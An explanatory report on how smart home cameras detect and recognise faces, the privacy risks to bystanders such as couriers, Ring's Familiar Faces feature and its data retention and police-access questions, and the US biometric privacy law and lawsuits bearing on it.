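# Face detection in smart home cameras: privacy and security risks and proposed protections

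## How a home camera finds and recognises a face

A smart home camera is an internet-connected video camera, mounted in a room, under the eaves or in a doorbell, that sends footage and alerts to its owner's phone. Many models also analyse the picture. Face detection finds whether an image contains a face, and where, but not whose it is. Face recognition compares that face with stored ones to name the person. To do this, the software computes a faceprint, a list of numbers that describes a face well enough to pick out the same person again. A box drawn around a face can't be used this way, and much of the privacy argument depends on this difference.

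The owner chose to install the camera and controls its account, but the couriers, guests, cleaners, neighbours and other bystanders who pass through the frame did not choose to have it there.

Estimates of how many homes have a camera vary widely. The highest current figure for the United States is 74.9 million households, or 61% of the total, which *STICKFIGURE* (Han and Wu, 2026) takes from an April 2026 market report. That report is based on an online survey of 2,435 adults and counts any indoor or outdoor security camera. The research firm Parks Associates gives much lower figures. Its *New consumer research highlights rising interest in security services* reports that 33% of US households with internet own a smart camera, and Telecompetitor's *A Quarter of Households Have Security Services* gives the firm's figure for smart video devices of any kind as about 35%. For video doorbells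 alone, Parks Associates' *Cameras at the Crossroads* reports ownership in 27% of internet households, or roughly 33 million homes, while a Reviews.org survey of 1,000 adults, summarised in PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026), found 39%, and the survey behind the 61% figure found 48%.

The figures of 33 million (27%) and 74.9 million (61%) both imply about 122 million households, so different household totals do not explain the gap. Some of it may arise because a "security camera" need not be a smart one. But the doorbell figures differ about as much, so the surveys probably also reached different kinds of people. These figures support no estimate more precise than between a third and three fifths of US households.

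European statistics offices use a wider category that includes alarms. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 12% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used internet-connected home security devices in 2024. Ireland's national statistics office, the CSO, put the figure there at 30% in the first half of that year, up from 17% in 2022. None of these figures separates cameras that recognise faces from cameras that only record.

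### From movement to a name

Suppose a stranger walks up to a front door where the owner has stored the faces of the family.

Analysing every frame would waste power, so the camera idles until it detects motion. Han and Wu measured the saving on a camera they built to track body posture. It does not recognise faces, but a motion trigger works the same way in either case. Their camera checks for motion once a second, switches to full analysis when something moves, and returns to idling after about five seconds of stillness. Idling cut the processor's current draw by about 63%.

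Next the software looks for a face. Frigate, a program that turns a home computer into a video recorder for security cameras, first looks for a person and then for a face within the person's outline. A face detector returns a box and a score between 0 and 1 for how face-like its contents are. By default, according to Frigate's *Face Recognition* documentation, the program tries to recognise a face only if it scores at least 0.7 and covers at least 750 pixels, or about 27 by 27. Raising the minimum score lets through fewer things that are not faces but misses more real ones. The *Facial Recognition* page for Immich, a home photo library, advises against setting the minimum below 0.5 or as high as 0.9.

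A system that stops here does only face detection. It can start a recording, send an alert that somebody is at the door, or blur the face, but it cannot tell a stranger from the owner's mother.

If a system also recognises faces, it first has to make them comparable, because people appear at different angles and distances. In a step called alignment, the software finds five landmarks (usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), then rotates and scales the picture until the landmarks are in standard positions. Alignment helps most with faces that are turned aside or partly covered, according to *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026), which describes a robot that recognises visitors.

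A neural network then turns the aligned face into a faceprint, typically a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on labelled photographs until pictures of the same person gave faceprints that were close together and pictures of different people gave faceprints that were far apart. No single number represents a feature a person could name, such as the width of the nose. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system, gives the size of a 512-number faceprint as about 2 kilobytes. A million of them would therefore fit in 2 gigabytes, so storage cost gives nobody a reason to delete them.

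da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, follows the shrinkage from start to finish: about 2 million pixel values in the scene, 5 landmarks, 12,544 pixels in the aligned face, 512 numbers, one similarity score, one yes or no. Da Hora wants face recognition abolished, on the ground that institutions end up treating the numbers as the person. One can reject that conclusion and still accept a narrower point in the same paper, that the final "yes" only ever means "close enough".

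To measure how close two faceprints are, systems commonly scale each one to length 1, as *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) does for a program that keeps checking who is using a device. The similarity of the two faceprints is then their dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. It ranges from -1 to 1, and a higher value means the faceprints are more alike. As an example with three numbers instead of 512, suppose the owner's stored faceprint is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and two people come to the door.

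- The owner, in different light, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.
- The stranger gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The match threshold is the score above which the system treats two faceprints as the same person. At a threshold of 0.7, the software names the owner and leaves the stranger unnamed. At 0.4, it gives the stranger the owner's name, and at 0.97, it no longer recognises the owner.

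Developers pick very different thresholds. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35 and the robot receptionist 0.4. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses 0.72. On 200 test pairs, 93% of that system's reported matches were correct, and it found 81% of the true matches. The access-control system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) requires both a straight-line distance below 1.0 and a similarity above 0.4. For faceprints of length 1, similarity equals 1 minus half the squared distance, so any distance below 1.0 gives a similarity above 0.5 and the second condition has no effect. Thresholds from different systems are hard to compare because each network spaces faces differently.

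The risk of mistaking one person for another is usually measured by the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Even a small rate adds up, because the software compares each visitor with every stored face. For example, a camera that compares 50 strangers a day with 20 stored faces makes 1,000 comparisons a day. At a hypothetical false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it would identify a stranger as a family member about once every ten days. Raising the similarity threshold for a match makes this error rarer, but the camera then fails to recognise family members more often.

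Video allows some protection against misidentification that a single photograph does not. Frigate scores many frames while a person is in view, gives larger and closer faces more weight, and attaches a name only if the results agree. If four frames point to Tom and one to Sam, it chooses Tom. This helps with stray errors on blurred frames, but much less with a stranger who resembles somebody on the list. Frigate's documentation gives the example of a delivery driver whom the software repeatedly mistakes for the owner. The owner cannot teach the program that the driver is a different person, so the documentation advises leaving the driver as unknown and storing better pictures of the owner.

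When a stranger's face matches nobody, the simplest system labels it "Unknown" and discards its measurements. A system that groups repeat visitors keeps the measurements and compares later arrivals with them, so the owner learns that the same unknown person came on Monday and again on Thursday. The documentation of one hobby home-security project, also titled *Face Recognition*, describes a system that creates a record for each visitor who matches no household member. It keeps measurements for 24 hours in a fast store and for 30 days in a database. These measurements are not strictly faceprints, because they come from a general image network, but the record-keeping is the same. If the owner later enters a name, the system can link weeks of anonymous visits to that person.

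Last comes the alert, with a name if there is one. It is the only part of all this that the owner normally notices.

### Measuring everyone to name one person

The software computes a faceprint even for a stranger who never agreed to one, because it can only tell that a face matches nobody on the list by measuring it and comparing it with the faces on the list.

The algorithm in *Real-Time Multi-Modal Embedded Vision Framework for Object Detection Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) computes a faceprint for each face in the frame, compares it with the owner's, and then writes "Owner" or "Unknown" on the picture. The program also estimates emotions, but only for the owner, which is possible because it has already identified them by then. It can't restrict faceprints in the same way, because it uses them to determine whether a face is the owner's.

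*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* describes a package that returns the box, landmarks, faceprint and estimated age and gender of every face in view, all in a single pass. A product built on such a package "only detects" faces if the developer switches off or discards the other outputs, and a visitor at the door cannot check whether the developer has done so.

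A promise to recognise only familiar people means that the camera won't name strangers, but it still has to make faceprints of them. Designers can choose how long to keep a stranger's faceprint, from a fraction of a second to many months, and where it goes during that time.

A leaked faceprint is harder to put right than a leaked password. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically unscramble. At each login, it scrambles what the user types and checks that the two hashes match. This doesn't work for faces, because two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same numbers, and ordinary hashing turns the slightest difference into a completely different result. Unless its designers use more specialised cryptography, a face recognition system has to store faceprints in a form it can compare, which lets a thief compare them too.

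A person whose faceprint is stolen cannot change their face as they would change a password. The operator can switch to a different neural network, whose faceprints are not comparable with the old ones, so the stolen faceprints will not work in the new system. But anyone who runs the old network can still use them, and such networks are often public. Frigate, for example, downloads its own from the code-sharing site GitHub. A thief with the right network could compute faceprints from photographs found elsewhere until one matched, or attempt template inversion, which reconstructs a usable image of the face from its faceprint. A bystander is in a worse position than the camera's owner, because they have no account and so probably no way to hear of the leak.

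### Where the steps run

The camera itself nearly always checks for motion. The later steps can run on the camera, on a hub or computer elsewhere in the home, or on the company's servers. Processing on the camera or hub counts as on-device processing, while processing on the servers after an upload counts as cloud processing.

| Design | Where matching runs | What leaves the home |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | On the camera itself | Alerts, and video if the owner stores it online |
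| Home hub | On a box or computer in the home | Alerts, and video if the owner stores it online |
| Split | On the company's servers, after the device has encoded the face | A compact code for each face |
| Cloud | On the company's servers | Video or images of everyone in view |

Hardware explains part of the choice. Han and Wu report that cameras built around the simplest chips have a few megabytes of permanent storage and at most about one megabyte of working memory, which is too little for many image-analysis networks. A hub has more storage and memory. Frigate's smaller recognition network runs on most ordinary processors, while the larger and more accurate one needs a graphics chip or similar hardware. Frigate needs the internet once, to download the networks, and can then recognise faces offline.

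The split design is less private than it sounds. In *Sustainable Face Recognition on Low-Power Devices with VQ-VAE Embeddings* (2026), the device finds the face, aligns it, compresses it into a short code and sends only the code to the server. The server then rebuilds a picture of the face from the code and computes the faceprint from that picture, so the company still ends up with a picture of the face even though no photograph leaves the home.

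A camera labelled "on-device" may still upload every visitor's face, because where a camera matches faces and where it stores video are separate decisions. Consumer Reports' *Facial Recognition Is Coming to Your Neighborhood Through Home Security Cameras*, which predates Ring's Familiar Faces feature, sorts cameras by both. Most of the brands it lists recognised faces locally but stored the video in the cloud.

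Ordinary encryption protects video on its way to the company's servers and in storage, but the company holds the keys and can view the video. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys only on the owner's devices, so the company cannot view the video it stores or run face recognition on it. The camera system must then match faces in the home or not offer face recognition.

### Who could misuse the data

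The company comes first because it holds the most data under cloud processing. An employee might look at footage without good reason, or management might find a new use for the data. Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, considers cloud systems the bigger concern because the company could sell data to brokers or pass it to police without the owner's knowledge. On-device matching and end-to-end encryption together remove most of this risk, if the software does what the company claims.

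Outside intruders can break into the company's servers, which may expose many homes, or into a single owner's account by guessing the password. Keeping faceprints at home makes the servers a less valuable target, but it doesn't protect an owner with a weak password.

Police can bring a legal demand for footage to the company or the owner. Some companies have also reserved the right to share footage without a demand or consent. Consumer Reports cites policies at Eufy and Google Nest that allowed this for cloud footage in a potentially life-threatening emergency. A home camera compares faces only with those its owner has stored, so it cannot name an unknown burglar. But police who obtain the footage can run it through their own recognition system, which can identify a bystander even if the camera has no face recognition.

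The owner is the hardest person for any technical protection to guard against, because the owner holds the password, the keys and the list of names. Brookman can imagine "coercive and abusive applications" in which a household tracks adults or children without their knowledge. Encryption that shuts out the company does not restrict a controlling partner or employer who owns the camera.

Somebody may also try to fool the camera with a presentation attack, using a photograph, a screen or a mask to pass as someone else. A wrong match may do little harm if it only puts the wrong name in an alert, but some door locks now use face recognition too, and there it lets the attacker in.

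## Ring's Familiar Faces feature

Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, launched face recognition in the United States in December 2025 under the name Familiar Faces. The feature reached the UK in April 2026, according to *Your Ring doorbell just unlocked a clever upgrade* (Brown, 2026). The owner's phone shows "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door", and the owner can silence alerts about people who come and go all day. The feature uses cloud processing.

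Owners have to switch the feature on. According to *Familiar Faces*, Ring's help page for North American customers, the feature also needs a subscription or a trial, can be managed only by the account's owner, and does not work with end-to-end encryption. Ring does not offer it in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) or Quebec because of local laws. At launch it needed a 2K or 4K camera, but it now works with many 1080p models, such as the Video Doorbell 2. A doorbell installed years ago can therefore start recognising visitors without looking any different.

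### One courier's visits

When the owner has switched the feature on, 2K and 4K cameras can recognise faces up to about 3 to 4 metres away, and 1080p cameras up to about 2 metres, according to the help page. They work best in daylight and when a person walks straight towards them, as a courier delivering a parcel does. Somebody crossing the view on a pavement 10 metres away may appear in the video, but the software probably cannot recognise them.

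The video goes to Ring's servers, where software measures the courier's face and compares it with the faces in the owner's library. On the first visit nothing matches, so Ring creates an unnamed profile labeled New Face and sends the owner the alert "New Face at Front Door". If a helmet, sunglasses or bad light hides too much of the face, the owner gets an ordinary person alert.

Ring recognises the courier on the second visit by matching them to the unnamed profile, even if nobody ever names it. Ring's rule for deleting unnamed profiles depends on whether its cameras have recognised the person again, which the software can only establish by comparing faceprints. In a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who had questioned the feature, Amazon (2025) instead described recognition as starting once the owner has tagged a face.

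The owner can name a face at any time, from the library or from a video marked New Face. Ring's launch announcement, *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), lists "regular delivery drivers" among the people an owner might want to add. Once a driver is named, the name appears in alerts, in the camera's timeline and in written descriptions of the videos. Other people with shared access to the camera also see it in their alerts. The owner can filter the recordings by person to see every saved video of the driver and the time of each visit, a record few owners would have compiled by hand from weeks of footage.

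On its help page, Ring asks owners to notify the people they save as Familiar Faces and warns that some laws require visitors' explicit consent before the owner turns the feature on. The page does not describe any check by Ring that owners have notified people or obtained consent.

A library holds up to 50 profiles, and unnamed visitors seem to count toward that limit. Ring's launch announcement describes the limit as room for 50 people the owner knows, but its help page says that named and unnamed faces are kept in the same library and that owners should delete profiles when it is full. At a busy door, unnamed visitors could fill the library fairly quickly.

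### How long Ring keeps a face

Ring and Amazon have given different accounts of when unnamed faces are deleted. Before the launch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asked in writing what happens to the biometric data of a person the owner never tags. Amazon answered that it depends on the owner's video retention period, which ranges from 30 to 180 days. The letter to Markey and the launch announcement both give a fixed period of 30 days.

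| Statement | Unnamed face | Named face |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon to EFF, before the launch | Goes if the person does not reappear within the owner's video retention period (30 to 180 days) | Goes when the owner deletes it |
| Amazon to Markey, November 2025 | Goes after 30 days | Stays until the owner deletes it |
| Ring at launch, December 2025 | Goes after 30 days | Owner can remove it at any time; "unused profiles" go after 30 days |
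| Ring help page, current version | Goes after 30 days without another recognition | Stays until the owner deletes it, or until the cameras recognise nobody for 180 days |

The current help page combines the 30-day period from the letter to Markey with the condition about reappearing from the answer to EFF. The condition matters more than the number because each reappearance restarts the 30 days. A courier who delivers once disappears from the library after 30 days, but the unnamed profile of a courier who comes every three weeks can stay in the library indefinitely. "Removed after 30 days" is therefore misleading for regular visitors, who are the people the system can follow over time.

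The 180-day rule offers less protection than it appears to, because it applies to the whole library rather than to each profile. If the owner has named a courier who then moves to another route, the courier's profile stays for as long as the cameras keep recognising anyone else. In an occupied house they will recognise a resident most days, so the profile lasts until the owner deletes it, as Amazon also told Markey.

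When the owner switches the feature off, recognition stops, but Ring deletes the saved profiles only 180 days after the last recognition, unless the owner removes them sooner. The same applies when a subscription lapses.

Deleting a profile removes the face data and the images Ring used for recognition. But if the person, such as a courier, comes back, the camera adds them to the library again as a New Face. The help page doesn't describe a way to exempt someone, and an exemption would be awkward to build because the software would have to keep the person's faceprint to recognise and skip their face.

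### Notice, consent and deletion

Markey (2025) asked Amazon in an October 2025 letter to abandon the feature before it launched. His main objection was that the opt-in protects only the camera's owner, because the people in front of the camera get neither notice nor a chance to refuse face recognition. EFF made the same argument and listed postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies among the people affected. Senator Markey's office later said in a press release, *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), that delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, face the greatest threat.

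Amazon leaves it to the owner to obtain consent. When an owner turns the feature on, the app displays a message that the law may require consent. Markey asked separately how Amazon tells people approaching a house that its cameras may collect their biometric data. Amazon referred to the same message, which only the owner sees, so its reply does not resolve the objection. A court is now considering whether the law allows Amazon to pass this duty to owners, in a class action reported in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026).

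Deletion also depends on the device's owner. When asked whether people other than owners could have their data deleted, Amazon replied that anyone who appears in someone else's recording should contact the device's owner. The question also covered face recognition, while the answer addressed only video, but non-owners must rely on the owner in both cases because only the account's owner can delete a face profile. Markey (2026) objected in a second letter that people would have to make a separate request for every home they visit.

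Getting a profile deleted is a small nuisance for a family friend but close to impossible for a courier. On a hypothetical route of 1,000 addresses where one in fifty has the feature on, the courier would need to persuade 20 households to delete the profile, without knowing which 20, since a doorbell that recognises faces looks the same as an ordinary one. Each household would also have to delete the profile again after the next delivery.

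British visitors have stronger formal rights. Ring's UK help page, *Familiar Faces (beta)*, tells owners that visitors may withdraw consent at any time and that the owner must then remove their profile "without delay". But to withdraw consent, the courier still has to find the right household, and the UK version also adds clearly visible faces to the library automatically. Even after deleting the courier's profile, an owner who keeps the feature on cannot stop the next visit from creating another.

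Amazon told EFF that it encrypts face data in transit and in storage, restricts access and isolates its databases. These measures make theft harder, but they do not prevent Ring itself from accessing the data. Misuse by insiders is a real concern because Ring employees' access to customers' videos was at issue in a 2023 federal case.

Amazon told EFF that Ring does not use biometric data from Familiar Faces to train models. It gave Markey a narrower promise not to train on "customers' biometric data", with an exception for limited data sets whose participants had expressly consented, for example in beta trials. A courier is neither Ring's customer nor a participant in a trial that the householder joined. Ring may well intend the promise to Markey to cover everyone, but only the answer to EFF clearly does.

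Markey also asked about accuracy across demographic groups. EFF shares this concern because face recognition has shown higher error rates for some people, most prominently dark-skinned women. Amazon replied that it tests for such differences before deployment but does not publish detailed results. When asked about privacy assessments or third-party audits, it described only assessments by its own staff. Outsiders therefore have no figure for how often Ring's software misidentifies people.

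### Could Ring search every camera for one person?

Finally, EFF asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a particular person, in the past or in real time, if police compelled it to. EFF also asked whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Amazon answered only "No". TechRepublic's *Amazon’s Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* took the answer to mean that Amazon lacks the technical infrastructure for such a search.

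That may accurately describe what Ring runs today. Each library belongs to one account, and Ring promised in its launch announcement that face data "stays private to your account". A courier saved in 20 households' libraries has 20 separate profiles, perhaps under different names, and nothing in Ring's public documents suggests that its software links them.

The architecture would not prevent Ring from linking them, though. Ring's servers hold the face data in a form they can use, because they compare each new arrival with it. All accounts probably use the same neural network, which would make faceprints from different houses comparable. To search for the courier, Ring would compute a faceprint from a photograph and compare it with every library. At about 2 kilobytes per faceprint, a million libraries of 50 faces each would take up roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Ring would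 have to write the search software and remove its own barriers between accounts, but it would not need new cameras or data.

Such a search would miss homes without the feature and strangers whose profiles had expired. It would also produce wrong matches. At a hypothetical false match rate of 1 in a million, comparing one face with 50 million others would produce about 50 of them. Restricting the search to 1,000 homes in one town cuts the comparisons to 50,000 and the expected number of wrong matches to 0.05. Police would often want to search just one neighbourhood, and that is also the kind of search most likely to work.

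Ring already runs a neighbourhood search for missing dogs, which it describes in *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. When somebody reports a missing dog in the Ring app, software looks for a match in recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner receives a picture of the dog and the relevant footage, and decides whether to share the footage. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who started it is still looking. That person doesn't need a Ring camera or a subscription, according to Ring's list of common questions, but cameras can take part only if their owners pay for saved video.

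Consumer Reports found that Search Party is on by default and scans footage automatically when a new report arrives. Unless owners have turned the feature off, they can decide only after the scan, when they choose whether to share a result.

Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers found it sinister. Markey wrote that week that the underlying technology "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans". This overstates what Search Party does, because software that matches dogs does not necessarily compute human faceprints. EFF's *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* argues more carefully that Ring could combine Search Party with Familiar Faces. Search Party can send one query to many households' recordings, and Familiar Faces can recognise a person. Together they provide most of what EFF had asked about, but Search Party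 returns its results to each camera's owner, and a search for the police would have to return them to Ring.

Amazon's "No" is therefore credible as a statement about what Ring has built. It does not show that such a search would be hard for Ring to build, and later management could add one without physically changing any doorbells.

End-to-end encryption would prevent such a search, but the owner must turn it on, and doing so disables Familiar Faces, video search and shared access. In August 2026 Ring announced a compromise called TAKE, which Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes in technical detail. TAKE encrypts video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring keeps its copy of each key for 24 hours in a sealed part of its cloud, uses it to run the features the owner has turned on, and then deletes it. After that, Ring can process the recording only if the owner's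 app supplies the key. Amazon began rolling TAKE out in September 2026 and plans to make it the default for all Ring customers.

Under TAKE, Ring could no longer search months of footage for the courier on its own. But the white paper covers only video and its audio, and doesn't mention Familiar Faces or faceprints. A 24-hour limit would be hard to apply to faceprints, because the software needs Monday's faceprint to recognise the courier the following Monday. So Ring may lose access to the video of a delivery after a day but keep a usable faceprint of the courier for a month or much longer.

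### What police can ask for

Markey asked whether Amazon shares biometric data from Ring doorbells with police, voluntarily or when legally required. Amazon referred him to its published guidelines for police. It said that police have no access to live video through Ring. It also said that Ring shares no biometric data through the service that 2,723 police departments use to communicate with residents in its Neighbors app.

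Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* do not mention face data. They distinguish "content", such as videos, from "non-content", such as the owner's name and address. Ring will not hand over content in response to a subpoena but may produce it under a search warrant. Ring defines content as the contents of data files stored in a user's account. A library of faces seems to fit that definition, in which case police would need a warrant, but Ring has not said so. Ring also reserves the right to respond immediately to urgent requests when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

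TAKE makes the gap more important. According to the guidelines, Ring has no access to videos under TAKE or end-to-end encryption. TechSpot reported that, for those customers, Ring can give police only non-video information and encrypted video files that it cannot open. A named profile with a photograph of the courier is not a video, so if Ring can still read it, it may be the most revealing information police could still obtain with a warrant.

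The guidelines offer some protection against broad searches. Ring states that it would object to a subpoena for the locations of all its devices in a city, and it would probably also object to a demand to identify every camera that had captured the courier. If Ring lost or chose not to object, its policy is normally to notify the account's owner before disclosing anything, but the policy doesn't provide for notifying the courier.

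In February 2026, Ring also ended a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which runs a network of licence plate readers for police. The partnership would have let police forces that use Flock's software ask Ring owners for footage, so ending it closed one way a courier's face might have reached a police recognition system. The decision did not change what Familiar Faces collects. In *Markey Statement on End of Amazon Ring and Flock Partnership*, Senator Markey called it "a good first step" and asked Amazon to remove face recognition from its doorbells as well. Amazon has kept the feature and extended it to the UK.

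## Lawsuits and data protection law on faces recorded at the door

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so whether a company may measure a courier's face depends largely on the state or city where the courier is. Ring does not offer its Familiar Faces feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec, but does offer it in states that border Illinois.

### The laws Ring avoids

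Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers scans of the face or hand, fingerprints, voiceprints and eye scans, but not photographs. As Judge Nelson (2024) explains in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, before collecting such data a private entity must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and must get their written authorisation. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the purpose is met or within three years of the person's last dealings with the entity, whichever comes first.

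The act lets people sue a company that violates their rights and recover at least $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about a theme park that had taken a boy's thumbprint, that a plaintiff need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 it held that every scan could count as a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company that keeps collecting the same data in the same way. Even so, a doorbell company that negligently violated the act by measuring the faces of 500,000 people in Illinois would owe at least $500 million if all of them sued and won.

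Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so a courier in Texas cannot sue under it. Portland bans private entities from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, and lets people sue over violations. Its ordinance exempts private residences, so Ring may be avoiding the city out of caution, or because some of its customers are businesses. Quebec requires express consent before anyone uses biometrics to check identity, and companies must report a biometric database to the province's privacy regulator before using it.

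EFF sees Ring's decision not to offer the feature in Illinois and Texas as a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny there. That overstates the case a little, since a company facing damages on this scale might withhold the feature even if it thought it would probably win. But Ring clearly can switch the feature off by location, and the plaintiffs in the newer lawsuits emphasize this.

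### Wise v. Ring

Michelle Wise sued Ring under BIPA in 2020, five years before Familiar Faces existed. She alleged that Ring had used customers' footage to improve face recognition technology and created millions of face templates (faceprints) of Illinois residents without their consent. Her proposed class consisted entirely of bystanders and excluded anyone who had bought a Ring camera.

Ring argued that it didn't know who these people were, and that a face scan is not biometric data under BIPA unless something such as a name, address or phone number ties it to a person. Most companies sued under BIPA have an account or an employment record for the plaintiff, and Ring had neither. It asked the federal court in Seattle to dismiss the case before any exchange of evidence.

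In *Wise v. Ring LLC*, Judge Coughenour (2022) refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Wise had alleged that Ring was building a system to tag visitors as safe or suspicious. She cited Ring's 2018 patent filings, which described matching photographs uploaded by police or homeowners against people walking past its cameras. Coughenour reasoned that if these allegations were true, Ring could identify at least some visitors. Whether it actually could would have to be decided on the evidence.

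Ring also asked the court to strike the proposed class, arguing that nobody could know who was in it. Judge Coughenour called that premature because some of the necessary information was solely in Ring's control.

The ruling did not decide what Ring had done with anyone's face. It is unclear how the case ended. Law360's *Wise v. Ring LLC* (2020) shows no verdict or settlement and lists the case under Judge Kymberly Evanson, who now also presides over the lawsuit about Familiar Faces.

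### Zellmer v. Meta and the face that matches nobody

Ring had relied on a California ruling in favour of Facebook. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the appeal from that ruling. The plaintiff, Clayton Zellmer, had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which proposed names for the people in a photo, measured his face.

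The lower court had found it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers. Nelson, writing for the appeals court, rejected this outright. The act forbids collecting the data of "a person's or a customer's" without consent, and the word "person" would be pointless if the act protected only customers. He did not excuse a company from asking every stranger just because it might be impractical.

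Zellmer still lost the case against Facebook. Facebook's software found and aligned faces much as a home camera does, then turned each face into a string of numbers that Facebook called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had enabled face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not it matched.

The dispute was about the signature. Nelson held that a "biometric identifier" must be able to identify someone, even though the act lists scans of face geometry as identifiers without adding that condition. On the evidence before the court, Zellmer's signature could not identify him. It existed for a fraction of a second and revealed no facial features, and nobody could reverse-engineer it to learn about him. Facebook kept templates only for its users, so it had no template of Zellmer to compare with the signature.

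The law firm Mintz (2024) thinks the point about working backwards from a signature to a face was one of two that persuaded the court. That point depended on a declaration in the case about one company's faceprints, so it would not settle whether somebody could reconstruct a face from another company's. The lack of a stored match seems the stronger ground, but it leads to an odd result, because the same software would have produced the same kind of signature for a Facebook user, and then a name. Zellmer's signature was useless for identification because the rest of Facebook's system had no template of him and threw the signature away.

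The ruling favors cameras that only detect faces, because they produce only a box around the face or a cropped image of it and never create a face signature.

BIPA is harder to apply to face recognition. If a camera measures a courier's face, finds no match and deletes the faceprint at once, the situation is very close to Zellmer's, and BIPA would probably not apply under the Ninth Circuit's reading. But a faceprint saved under the name "Tom, UPS" identifies Tom, and a company would struggle to argue otherwise.

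Ring's unnamed profiles fall in between, because Ring can recognise the courier next time but may never learn a name. Ring could cite the dictionary definition Nelson used, under which to identify is to ascertain someone's identity, and argue that "the same unknown person as on Monday" is not an identity. The courier could answer that a fingerprint carries no name either. Nelson accepted that fingerprints count because each is unique to a person and can identify them "in the proper context", and a library built to recognise returning faces seems to be such a context. I expect a court would find the courier's argument stronger, at least once the system has made a second match.

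It is uncertain how far other courts will follow the Ninth Circuit. Law professor Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that a federal court in the West is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that the Illinois Supreme Court might eventually have to settle the matter.

### The 2026 lawsuits

Neither Ring nor Google offers face recognition on its home cameras in Illinois, so bystanders elsewhere have had to sue under laws not written with faceprints in mind.

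Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. In the complaint, Hecht Partners' *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc. and Ring LLC* (2026), he alleges that the Familiar Faces feature collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives, and says he believes Ring still has it. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature had collected, with a subclass for Virginia. The plaintiffs amended the complaint within about a week, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). The law firm Hagens Berman now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*.

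Sigwalt's original complaint made six claims:

- unfair and deceptive practices under Virginia's consumer protection law, including breaches of the state's data protection act
- use of his picture for trade without written consent
- computer invasion of privacy, under Virginia's computer crimes law
- intrusion upon seclusion, the common-law wrong of prying into someone's private affairs
- negligence
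- unjust enrichment, meaning that Ring profited from data it should have paid for or left alone

Several of Sigwalt's claims against Ring have weaknesses. Virginia's data protection act treats biometric data as sensitive and requires consent, but it excludes data generated from video recordings, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The Virginia Supreme Court has said that the legislature implicitly ruled out other privacy claims, such as intrusion upon seclusion, when it provided a claim for the commercial use of a person's name or picture. That would hurt the Virginia subclass, though people in many other states could still bring an intrusion claim. For unjust enrichment, Sigwalt cites estimates that one person's face data is worth $20 to $134, but these are based on savings in fraud prevention and operations, which are quite different from what Ring gains by recognising a visitor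 on a porch.

In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. Kimery (2026) reports in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* that they argue the plaintiffs have not shown that the feature processed their own faces, and cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise. The second argument fits Virginia well, because its legislature wrote rules for biometric data and chose not to let individuals sue. The plaintiffs can reply that consumer protection laws are deliberately broad so that they cover practices no legislature has foreseen. The motion was still pending when Kimery's report was published on 22 September.

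Google faces similar allegations over Familiar Face Detection, the equivalent feature on its Nest cameras. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* reports that Virginia residents brought the first case. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, identifies three cases, filed between 29 June and 17 July. Judge Edward Davila combined them on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a single amended complaint. Daily Journal's *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent* (2026) describes a suit under California and Virginia privacy laws. Its filing date matches none of the three, so there may have been a fourth case.

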